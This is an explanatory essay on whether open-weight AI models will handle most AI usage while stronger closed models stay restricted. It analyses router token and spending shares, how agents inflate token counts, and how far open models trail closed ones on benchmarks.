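# Will open-weight models dominate AI usage while a few frontier systems stay closed?

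## The argument that AI use will split between open and closed models

A large language model is a computer program that reads and generates text using its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers its developer sets during training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, alter and keep the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Several researchers and investors expect open-weight models to do most of the world's AI work while a few stronger models stay closed. In the full version of this bifurcation argument, only large companies and governments would get to use the strongest closed models.

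### Terms

Inference, or running a trained model, takes computing power, and providers usually charge for it by the token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Business customers mostly buy inference through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send tokens to the provider's servers and get tokens back. They do this for open-weight models too. Hosting companies such as Together and Fireworks run the same published weights and compete on price, so many customers of an open-weight model never download it. A router, such as OpenRouter, gives a customer one connection to many developers' models.

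An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as web search or code execution, until it finishes a multi-step task. Agents use far more tokens than people typing into a chat window because they repeatedly call the model and re-read their own earlier work, sometimes hundreds of times. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), agents sent 79% of the tokens on that router in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. If use is measured in tokens, a claim about "most AI use" is therefore largely a claim about which models agents call.

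The weights are also only part of an agent. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes current AI systems in *What comes next with open models* (March 2026) as a mix of weights, tools and a harness, the software that joins the other two into a product. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, are examples. A closed developer designs all the parts together, while an open-weight developer supplies the weights and mostly leaves the rest to others.

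People in the field often say "open-source" when they mean "open-weight". Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks AI developers for the equivalent, including enough information about the training data for someone else to build a comparable system. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for. Some developers do release more than the weights. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that published a national model's weights, data and training code, and the newsletter The Batch reported in *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* that Nvidia had released training datasets and recipes with its Nemotron 3 Super. The argument for a split depends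 only on access to the weights. A company that has them can run the model on its own machines, tune it and keep it whatever the developer later decides, though it cannot check what went into the model or train a successor the same way.

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date, and the public frontier counts only released models. Closed models have set the public frontier so far, and open-weight models have trailed by about four months, according to estimates that Mozilla collected. Open-weight developers keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

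### The five premises

1. Open-weight models will do most work well enough.
2. Price, control and ease of use will lead people to choose them for that work.
3. Some developers will keep releasing strong open-weight models.
4. Closed developers will stay ahead.
5. The strongest closed systems will be available only to large companies and governments.

The claim that open-weight models will account for most AI use depends on premises 1, 2 and 3 together. Take a company that uses AI to sort invoices, answer routine customer mail and occasionally design a new product. If an open-weight model handles the invoices and mail acceptably, and the company prefers a cheaper model that nobody can withdraw, most of its work goes to open weights. Any of the three premises could fail on its own. The open model may make too many mistakes. The company may keep its current closed product because switching is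 a nuisance. Or new open models may stop appearing, and the old ones may slowly become too weak for the company's needs.

The claim about the closed systems depends on premises 4 and 5. Under premise 4, these systems are stronger, but the argument must also assume that the extra strength is worth paying for on some tasks. Premise 5 determines who the buyers are. Without it, the market would still divide, but anyone with money could buy either kind. Premise 5 also depends on premise 4, because restricting access to a closed model keeps little from the public if they can download an equally strong one.

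Premises 1 and 4 are compatible only because premise 1 is about a threshold and premise 4 is about a ranking. A model some months behind the best can still be good enough to sort invoices, because that task does not get harder over time. But people's work does change, and if users bring harder tasks each time the models improve, the threshold rises with the frontier and premise 1 may never hold for them.

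Premise 5 would also affect the others, though it is hard to tell in which direction. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic each restricted what others could do with frontier models. The Batch's letter to readers that month, *Open platforms beat power plays*, described businesses and states speeding up efforts to secure AI that nobody else could cut off, which supports premise 2. But restriction also makes distillation harder. In *Cut Off* (May 2026), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht cites reports that distillation explains part of the success of followers such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If so, closing access would lengthen the lag and weaken premise 1. Lambert, however, predicts in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that changes to distillation will not decide the balance of capabilities.

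Whether open-weight models account for most AI use also depends on whether use is measured in tokens or spending. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that they processed 56% of the tokens on one router, Vercel's AI Gateway, in August 2026. Because those tokens are cheap, open-weight models can process most of the tokens but account for a small share of spending.

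### Who expects the split, and how far they go

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then an independent researcher, argued on the podcast No Priors on 20 March 2026 that AI use will split between open and closed models. Fortune covered the interview in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma 2026). According to the transcript on Versolexis, Karpathy said that open models were already quite good for the vast majority of consumer uses, and that many simple uses would run on people's own machines. He expected demand for frontier models to persist for "Nobel Prize" kinds of work, or for projects on the scale of rewriting Linux in another programming language. He also expected open models to reach what was then the frontier later that year, and the pattern to repeat.

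Karpathy allowed that demand for closed frontier models could be an extremely large share of the total. He also acknowledged that AI takes far more capital than Linux, which weakens the comparison between them. He wants the whole industry to have a common platform slightly behind the frontier, and he wished there were more frontier developers, because he distrusts decisions that two or three people make behind closed doors. So he asserts premises 1 and 4, largely assumes premise 3, and hopes for something close to the opposite of premise 5.

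In Lambert's version of the argument, published in Interconnects on 1 June 2026, closed and open models form two economies growing on "different exponentials". The closed economy has already taken off. Coding agents are the first large market in which people keep paying a steep premium for better models (Lambert would pay $2,000 a month for his), and he expects the sellers to settle into an oligopoly like that of cloud computing. In the open economy, several companies share the job of serving a model, customers can replace any of them, and prices fall to commodity levels. Once a business finds a model that is good enough for a task, it keeps it because setting it up again costs too much. The open economy grows more slowly, but Lambert expects it to be worth more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, with that value spread thinly over many firms.

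Karpathy divides work between open and closed models by difficulty, while Lambert, in his list of bets, divides it by how repetitive it is. Lambert expects closed models to dominate where a single user keeps presenting new problems, as a knowledge worker does with an assistant, and open models to spread through repetitive automation. The two criteria lead to different forecasts for the many office tasks that are easy but vary each time. Lambert's March essay adds that a closed agent would call on small specialised open models, perhaps ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper, as tools, so a single task would use both kinds of model.

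In July 2026, an unnamed investor predicted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* that open models would eventually handle 95% of enterprise queries, and that the remaining 5% might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. The investor did not explain how they reached these figures, so the estimate is best read as a sign of how lopsided some people in the business expect the split to be.

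None of them says that the public will be shut out. Lambert comes closest, because he expects closed developers to offer their best models through APIs later than in their own products, to save scarce computing capacity and hinder distillation. The delay would inconvenience software companies that build on the API, but subscribers to a developer's own coding agent would still have the best model.

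Leicht does take most of the further step. He wrote after Anthropic had limited its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected companies in April 2026, and after OpenAI had limited a comparable model. He sees three forces at work. Developers fear misuse and distillation. Computing power is scarce, so each new customer costs a lot to serve. And the US government, once it has a say over releases, is likely to use that power for other ends. The result might be a staged version of premise 5, in which a new model goes first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get it a few months after its development, often only inside a finished product and with too few tokens to use it well.

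A writer on the forum LessWrong went further in *Model access for third parties* (June 2026), calling it plausible that the current generation would be the last that developers deploy widely. The writer still expected models of the Mythos class to reach the public within weeks. One reader asked how AI companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The writer answered that existing models could spread to more users, that developers could win over investors with private demonstrations, and that governments might pay. The policy analyst Dean Ball made a stronger commercial objection in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted that month. He argued that developers earn their margins in the first few months after release, and that "no one is building $100 billion dollar data centers" to serve a hundred approved companies.

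A mild form of premise 5 was already true of the market in mid-2026. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) described levels of access ranging from free users to an insider class, with Mythos still limited to a small number of trusted organisations in July. Price can also limit access, even where no one has to approve users. Fable 5, the public model of the Mythos class, cost twice as much as Anthropic's previous model. Berjikly, in *Superintelligence, Sold Separately*, expects finance departments to decide which teams get the best AI more often than developers or governments will.

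Some forecasters accept the closed half of the argument but leave out the open half. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"* criticizes well-known scenarios, including AI 2027, for attributing nearly all of AI's large effects to closed models controlled by one or two developers and governments. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg argues against that concentration of control and says he wants everyone to have superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. He promises free and low-priced access to Meta's services, so the public could have the strongest systems without anyone publishing their weights. Premise 5 can therefore fail while premise 4 holds.

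### Rival forecasts

Open models might catch up completely, leaving no stronger closed tier to reserve. The best evidence for this is *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which divides the history of language models into three eras and scores the leading models of each on that era's benchmarks. In each era, open models took about half as long as in the one before to match the era's first closed model. They took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and about five to six in the current era of agents. This falls short of parity, because closed developers had released stronger models by the time open ones matched the first. The researchers also report that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, may outscore Fable 5 on their composite, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work.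 The investor Tunguz (2026) sees a cycle in which closed models pull ahead and open ones catch up but never take a clear lead. Lambert thinks open models could win outright only if progress stalled or somebody kept a scientific breakthrough hidden from the leading developers, and he considers both very unlikely.

Another argument accepts that closed models will stay more capable but denies that this will protect the closed companies' income. Gradient Flow's *Open Models Will Absorb Most of the AI Spend* (July 2026) predicts that open models will take most of the money and computing power as well as most of the volume. It argues that a closed model holds a clear lead for only two to six months before a competitor matches or distils it, and that customers learn to use the expensive model for planning and a cheap one for most of the work. Even a rarely used open-weight fallback limits what a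 closed provider can charge, it argues, provided the customer has tested it. Lambert also expects the larger total value to gather around open models, but he thinks the closed oligopoly will keep its pricing power, which the newsletter expects to erode. The newsletter concedes that American companies still dominate coding agents and that the gap there is not closing quickly. Coding is also the market in which customers have shown that they will pay a premium for closed models, so the disagreement depends on whether it is an exception or the first of many such markets.

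Closed models might also keep most of the usage because people go on buying them even though open models are good enough, in which case premise 2 fails. Nagle and Yue, in research that MIT Sloan described, found this pattern in five months of traffic on OpenRouter. Closed models had nearly 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, at an average of $1.86 per million tokens against 23 cents for open ones. Nagle pointed out that OpenRouter attracts customers who are more willing than most to try open models, so the closed share elsewhere was probably higher. But by August 2026, on Mozilla's count, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter were open-weight, so the forecast now depends on customers who buy directly from the developers. Usage in that market is still concentrated, and the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) puts three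 providers at roughly 88% of the API usage that US enterprises have in production. Mozilla's survey of developers suggests why that could last. Open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and Mozilla attributes the difference more to the tools around the models than to what the models can do.

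## What it means to dominate usage

People in this debate measure AI use by tokens, spending, requests, users and finished work. At the end of 2026, open-weight models processed most of the tokens on OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway, two routers that publish regular figures. Closed models accounted for most of the spending on both, and probably had most of the users in the market as a whole. There is no good public data on how requests split between open and closed models, and finished work is even harder to measure.

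### Tokens and money on two routers

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and 96% of its revenue from May to September 2025. The paper calculates revenue by multiplying each model's input and output tokens by its price, using the lowest price where several hosts served the same open model. Open models' weekly share of tokens ranged from 15% to 30%.

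People who repeat Nagle and Yue's numbers tend to leave out the sample they came from. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) gives both numbers as closed models' share of usage and revenue, without mentioning the router or the months studied. But Nagle and Yue studied only a narrow part of AI use. They leave out subscription chatbots, models that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data), and everything that runs on a user's own hardware.

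The estimate of token share also went out of date within a year. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used OpenRouter's logs, which record the model, host and number of tokens for each request but not the text. They added input and output tokens together and counted a model as open if its weights were public, whoever served it. They found that open models had about a third of tokens in late 2025, and thought the market had reached an equilibrium at roughly 30%. But OpenRouter reports that the open share rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later.

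Use of closed models also grew during this period. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first of those weeks and 250 trillion in the last. Closed models went from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to about 55 trillion, a fifteenfold rise, while open models grew more than a hundredfold. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds a similar pattern over a longer period. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the closed models of the four top US developers fell from 64% of OpenRouter's tokens to 23%, while their weekly volume rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion. On this router, at least, open models have taken most of the growth without reducing closed-model usage.

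Spending has moved much less. Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of customer spending on OpenRouter.

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, publishes the monthly *AI Gateway production index*, which measures the traffic that its customers' live applications send through its gateway. In the spring, Google led the index in tokens and Anthropic led in spending. Open-weight models had 11% of the tokens in April (Kitson gives 13%, so Vercel seems to have revised the figure later). Their share of tokens reached 29% in June, 36% in July and 56% in August, and by October it had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). Their share of spending stayed under 4% until June, then rose to 8.6% in July and 14% in August.

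There was more displacement on Vercel's gateway than on OpenRouter. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. Most of the share Google lost in July went to DeepSeek.

Vercel values every request at the developer's published list price, which leaves out any discounts that large customers negotiated. This is why Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calls the 14% "estimated" spending. Vercel's open-weight share for July covers only four Chinese developers that serve their own models at scale: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have also published open weights, so the true open share of tokens is probably somewhat higher.

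### What an open token costs

The two shares together give the price of an open token relative to a closed one. Suppose a router's customers buy N tokens for M dollars, and open models have a share T of the tokens and S of the spending. Customers then paid S × M dollars for T × N open tokens, and (1 − S) × M dollars for (1 − T) × N closed ones. Divide the average open price by the average closed price, and M and N cancel:

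(S / T) ÷ ((1 − S) / (1 − T))

In Vercel's August figures, open models accounted for 14% of spending (S) and 56% of tokens (T). S/T is 0.14/0.56, or 0.25, and (1 − S)/(1 − T) is 0.86/0.44, or 1.95, so an open token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one.

The formula agrees with prices that others measured directly. Nagle and Yue found that open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones, and the formula gives 16.7% from their two shares. Vercel reports that Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other developers in July. Anthropic had 65.1% of the spending and 29.8% of the tokens that month, and the formula also gives 4.4.

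| Data | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Price of an open token relative to a closed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 (Nagle and Yue) | 20.7% | 4.2% | 0.17 |
| Vercel's gateway, June 2026 (Vercel) | 29% | under 4% | 0.10 or less |
| Vercel's gateway, July 2026 (Vercel) | 36% | 8.6% | 0.17 |
| Vercel's gateway, August 2026 (Kitson) | 56% | 14% | 0.13 |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 (OpenRouter) | 78% | just over 25% | about 0.10 |

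The last column compares average bills, not models of equal quality, so it moves whenever customers change which models they buy. In the July jump, for example, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, new open-weight models built for long agent tasks, took a good share of traffic at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Their developers account for over 90% of the rise in open models' share of spending. Closed models' prices vary as well. OpenAI's cheapest model on the gateway, GPT-5-Nano, cost a sixth of the average token price, while Anthropic's cheapest cost just over two-thirds of it.

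If an open token costs a fraction r of a closed one, open models take half of the revenue only when their token share reaches 1/(1 + r). That is 89% of all tokens at an eighth of the price, and 91% at a tenth. Open models can therefore handle a very large majority of tokens for a long time while closed models keep most of the revenue. Beyond that point, open models' revenue share rises quickly as their token share grows. The investor who told Axios that open models would handle 95% of enterprise queries was in effect predicting that they would take about 70% of the revenue at Vercel's August prices, if shares of queries and tokens are the same. How much buyers pay for a token depends on the kind of work they are doing.

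### How agents inflate the count

Agents inflate token counts because they re-read their earlier work. At each step, the harness sends the model everything so far, including the instructions, the files and the results of earlier tool calls. This input grows steadily, so the total number of tokens processed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

On OpenRouter, API keys that behave like agents averaged 112 turns per conversation in October. An agent that runs for 112 steps and adds 1,500 tokens at each one finishes with 168,000 tokens of text. But the model rereads the accumulated text at each step, so it reads about 9.5 million tokens over the whole run, 56 times as much. The 1,500 is an assumption, but it implies an average request of about 85,000 tokens, close to the 86,200 OpenRouter measured for agentic keys. Keys that behave like people averaged about 3,500. Input made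 up 99% of agentic tokens that month.

Hosts keep this affordable by caching, which means storing the processed form of text the model has already read and charging less to reuse it. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token cost nearly 8 times as much as a cached one on average, and an output token cost 28 times as much as a cached one. Suppose the host in the example cached all the old text, and each 85,000-token request produced 850 tokens of output. Each request would then cost about as much as 15,000 uncached input tokens. Caching, along with cheaper models, probably explains why the price per million tokens was higher for agentic keys than for human ones in January ($1.00 against 82 cents) but far lower in November (12 cents against 41 cents).

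Agents' share of AI use depends heavily on the measure. On OpenRouter in November, they accounted for 79% of tokens, 54% of spending and 21% of requests.

This also means that nobody can work out the open share of requests from the open share of tokens. If nearly all agents used open models and people used closed ones, open models would have 78% of the tokens but only about 21% of the requests. With the same share of tokens, open models would have more than 90% of the requests if they served all the non-agentic traffic and closed models served some of the agents. Both request shares assume that requests within each group are of similar size. OpenRouter notes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used request counts to measure how far models had spread, citing 97.5 million API requests within four weeks.

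Token counts also rise when a model is inefficient. If a weaker model needs 30 steps for a job that a stronger one finishes in 10, it reads about eight times as many tokens, because each step rereads the earlier ones. This may account for some of the open models' lead in tokens, though the routers' figures can't show how much.

### Users and finished work

Closed models probably have their strongest claim to dominance in number of users, where the data are thinnest. Router figures count developers' accounts, not the people who use the software those developers build. They also miss the much larger number of people who use ChatGPT or other AI companies' own apps, which run mostly on closed models and don't go through routers.

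Even among developers, open models' share of usage depends on whether one counts customers or tokens. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that about one in eight enterprise customers of Vercel's gateway had at least one open-weight model in production in June 2026. Open models handled 29% of all tokens on the gateway that month, so a fairly small group of heavy users probably accounts for much of the volume. Heavy users also use many models. Teams that sent between 100 and 1,000 requests a month regularly used one model on average, while those that sent more than 10 million used 35. A team that uses both open and closed models counts as a user of each, so the two shares of users can add up to far more than 100%.

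The bifurcation argument is about finished work, which has no natural unit. Nagle and Yue come closest to measuring it by calculating replacement cost. They estimated what customers of open models would have paid to use the cheapest closed model with an equal or better benchmark score instead. Total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by only 1% to 3.5%. Valued that way, open models did roughly 5% to 7% of the work in the summer of 2025, much closer to their 4% share of revenue than to their 21% share of tokens. The figure is low partly because many open models had cheap closed rivals, such as the smallest versions of Google's Gemini.

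The same calculation for late 2026 would probably give a much higher number, since open models now handle most of the router's traffic, including some agent work that used to go almost entirely to closed models. Still, it suggests that open models' share of tokens probably overstates how much of the work they do, because so many of those tokens are cheap re-reading. Their share of spending probably understates it, because competition between hosts pushes the price of open models below what customers would be willing to pay. For OpenRouter's customers in November 2026, open models' share of finished work would then be somewhere between a quarter and three-quarters.

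### How much of the market the routers carry

All of this describes router users, who are unusual customers. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, call OpenRouter's buyers the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. Most are application developers who want to be able to switch models and can do so by changing one line of code. Large enterprises with negotiated contracts are absent, as are the model developers' own consumer products. Programming makes up half of the tokens that OpenRouter sorts by use. Aubakirova and colleagues are less concerned and call the platform's global scale and diversity "representative". On the question of open against closed models, Zhang and colleagues have the better case, because router users can switch more easily than a company that has spent a year testing one supplier's model.

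The routers are also small. Nagle and Yue compared OpenRouter with a survey-based estimate of company spending on model APIs, Google's published token totals, and an estimate of OpenAI's API revenue. They estimated that OpenRouter had between 0.3% and 1.06% of the market in 2025.

OpenRouter has grown a great deal since then, and there are two rough ways to update the estimate. Nagle and Yue put spending through OpenRouter at about $182 million for 2025, and OpenRouter says its customers spent nine times as much in the year to November 2026 as in the year before, which gives roughly $1.6 billion. Alternatively, Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts the company's own annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026. If all of that came from the 5.5% fee that OpenRouter charged in late 2025, customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year. Anthropic alone had annualised revenue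 of more than $65 billion by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so all the spending through OpenRouter, on every developer's models, was equal to about 2.5% to 4% of one closed developer's revenue. OpenRouter's share of the whole market seems to be about 1% or 2%.

Token volumes are messier to compare. Vercel describes its gateway's volume as tens of trillions of tokens a month. Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion a day by August, about twice what OpenAI's API processed daily at the end of March, as Cloutier and colleagues point out. Over a week, that is several times the 58 trillion a week that passed through OpenRouter in July. Constellation Research quotes a figure of more than 400 trillion a month for Together, another host. Google publishes totals for its API and for its whole platform. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's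 token volume had grown no faster than the total Google reports across all its products, so OpenRouter may not have grown much relative to Google by that measure.

Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Two reports about the host Fireworks, for example, are hard to reconcile. In August, Constellation Research reported 40 trillion tokens a day in total, more than 95% of them from models specialised on customers' own data, which implies at least 38 trillion from those models. In November, Lambert heard Fireworks give 40 trillion for the customised models alone and say that this part of the business had more than doubled since the summer. Lambert also tracks the host Baseten. Amazon and Microsoft probably serve a lot of open models too, but he has not seen either company break down its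 model-hosting services by type of model.

Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, provides evidence from outside the routers and hosts. It found that frontier models fell from about 53% of US businesses' usage in early August to 45% by September, as Fortune (2026) reported. The price those businesses paid per million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents. This looks like the same drift toward cheaper models, though not necessarily open ones, since a company that moves from OpenAI's best model to its smallest has also left the frontier. The 68 cents is still almost four times the roughly 18 cents that OpenRouter's figures imply for November. Even allowing for two months of falling prices, this suggests that ordinary businesses buy a more expensive, and probably more closed, mix of models.

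Open models' share of tokens on a small router is weak evidence of their share of the whole market. Suppose a router handles 2% of all tokens and sends 78% of those to open models. If open models have 20% of the tokens everywhere else, their share of the whole market is 0.02 × 0.78 + 0.98 × 0.20, or about 21%. If they have half of the tokens everywhere else, it is about 51%. Raising the router's open-model share from 31% to 78%, as happened on OpenRouter within a year, changes the total by less than one percentage point.

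The answer depends almost entirely on usage that nobody reports by type of model. The World Economic Forum estimates that three providers have 88% of US enterprises' API usage, which suggests that open models have well under 20% of it if those providers sell mainly closed models. The volumes at Fireworks and Together suggest a larger open share. Neither figure includes the many tokens processed by closed developers' own chatbots and coding agents. Closed models probably still process most of the world's tokens, but the margin could be small, and usage on routers, at least, has been shifting quickly toward open models.

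### Cases that are hard to count

Any such total also depends on how certain kinds of use are classified. Suppose a company takes Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, trains it further on its own contracts, and sells the result as a legal assistant while keeping the new weights private. A literal reading of the definition of an open-weight model excludes the assistant, because nobody else can download the finished model. It makes more sense to count it as open-weight use, because the bifurcation argument is about whether most AI use will run on published weights, and the assistant is built on them. The company can also move its model to another host, and no developer can withdraw it. Its customers have none of that control, so the product is closed to them, and a count of what users can download should exclude it.

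Whether specialised models count as open makes a big difference to the totals. If Fireworks, one of the largest hosts of open models, is right that more than 95% of its traffic comes from specialised models, a strict definition would count almost all of that traffic as closed. Adapting open models is also common among developers. Constellation Research cites a count of more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026.

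Use of an open model rented from its own developer is easier to classify. It belongs with the open models because other hosts can offer the same model, and Vercel's index also counts it as open. In September 2025, Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts selling one version of DeepSeek's model and only two, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, selling GPT-5. A customer who pays to use the model on DeepSeek's servers gets the same kind of service as an OpenAI customer and also sends data to the developer, but can switch hosts without changing models. That possibility holds the price down even for customers who stay.

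The exception is a model whose developer has promised to publish the weights but has not yet done so. Mozilla's rankings put such models in a separate category, "weights promised, not shipped". Customers have no other host until the weights are published, so the model counts as closed until then, and its use should count as open from the day of release.

Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to fit on the handset. If the model's weights are public, this is open-weight use that no router, host or billing system records. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* raises the same problem for small models run on ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards. Running a model locally does not make it open, though, since a phone maker can install a model without publishing its weights.

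Uncounted local use probably adds little to total token use. If a billion people each ran 10,000 tokens a day on their phones, they would use 10 trillion a day, a quarter of what Fireworks alone reported in August. Their use would add nothing to spending on tokens, because nobody pays for tokens run locally. But if we count users, those billion people would outnumber the customers of all routers and hosts combined.

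## How far open models trail closed ones

Premise 1 requires open-weight models to be good enough and premise 4 requires closed models to stay ahead, so both depend on the size of the gap between the two. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model on one general index. Other measurements since late 2025 range from two to about ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people tested and how they calculated the lag.

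### Lag and capability gap

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and the first open-weight model matching it. The capability gap is how far the best open-weight model is behind the best closed one on a given day. If the frontier rises by r points a year on some index and the lag is L years, the gap is r × L points. Faster frontier progress therefore widens the gap even if the lag stays the same.

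Progress at the frontier has sped up. The research group Epoch AI combines models' scores on many standard tests, called benchmarks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. A constant lag of four months is a gap of 2 points at the slower pace and almost 5 at the faster one.

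The effect is stronger for the length of task a model can finish, because that length grows exponentially. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If this length doubles every D months for closed models, and open models follow the same curve L months later, the length doubles L/D times during the lag. At any time, closed models can then handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as open models can.

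Mozilla fitted METR's data in September 2026 and estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months and that closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months. At that rate, a closed model's time horizon is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times that of an open model on the same day. Mozilla puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so an open model on the same day would manage about seven. If the doubling time fell to two months and the lag stayed at 4.4, the ratio would be about 4.6, and the open model would manage just over two and a half hours.

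Nobody knows the doubling time precisely. The blogger scaling01 estimates roughly four months for software engineering in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives 5.7 months for hacking tasks and reports that open models trail by the same amount, which makes the ratio 2. The table gives the ratio for a range of lags.

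| Lag | Task length doubles every 5.5 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4.4 months | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 7 months | 2.4 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 9 months | 3.1 | 4.8 | 23 |

Lengthening the lag from three months to nine doubles the ratio of closed to open models' task lengths at the slowest of these paces and multiplies it by eight at the fastest. Even if that ratio stays constant, the gap in hours grows as models improve. With a ratio of 1.74, closed models lead by about five hours when they can do 12-hour tasks and by about ten when they can do 24-hour ones.

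### General indexes

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest index score and found the latest date on which the closed leader was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

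The capability gap over the same period averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances 8 points in about seven months. Six months therefore seems a better summary of Epoch's data than the more widely quoted four months, which depends a good deal on the generous rule for ties. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

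*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, based on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when a public closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

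Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days between. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a stronger open model, so it is lowest on release day. If every new open leader arrived 64 days behind and held the lead for 60 days, people using the best open model would be 94 days behind on average. Epoch's method includes this waiting time.

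These figures all describe the best open model, which usually needs a rack of expensive chips. Mozilla found that, on Artificial Analysis's main index, the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. For someone who wants to run a model at home, the lag is therefore probably closer to a year than to three months.

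### Private tests

Developers know which public benchmarks people will quote and can train towards them. Cloutier and colleagues point out that this only requires building practice environments that closely resemble the benchmark's tasks. The score then rises faster than the model's usefulness. Closed developers do this too, so it shortens the measured lag only if open developers do more of it. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear to be right behind the best closed models. But Lambert also considers their models strong and thinks it naive to attribute their standing to overfitting.

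In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed closed models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about level with closed models that were two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which CAISI had fixed before seeing any results, the model was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The suite covered five fields and included two non-public sets of tasks.

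V4 compares better with closed models on two public tests than on a private one. It scored 97% on a public test of competition mathematics, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 92%. On a public test of fixing bugs in real software, it scored 74% to Opus's 79%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 44% to Opus's 60% and GPT-5.5's 78%. Training towards public tests may not fully explain this pattern, because several of those tests have also become too easy. When every leading model scores above 90%, a test can hardly distinguish between them.

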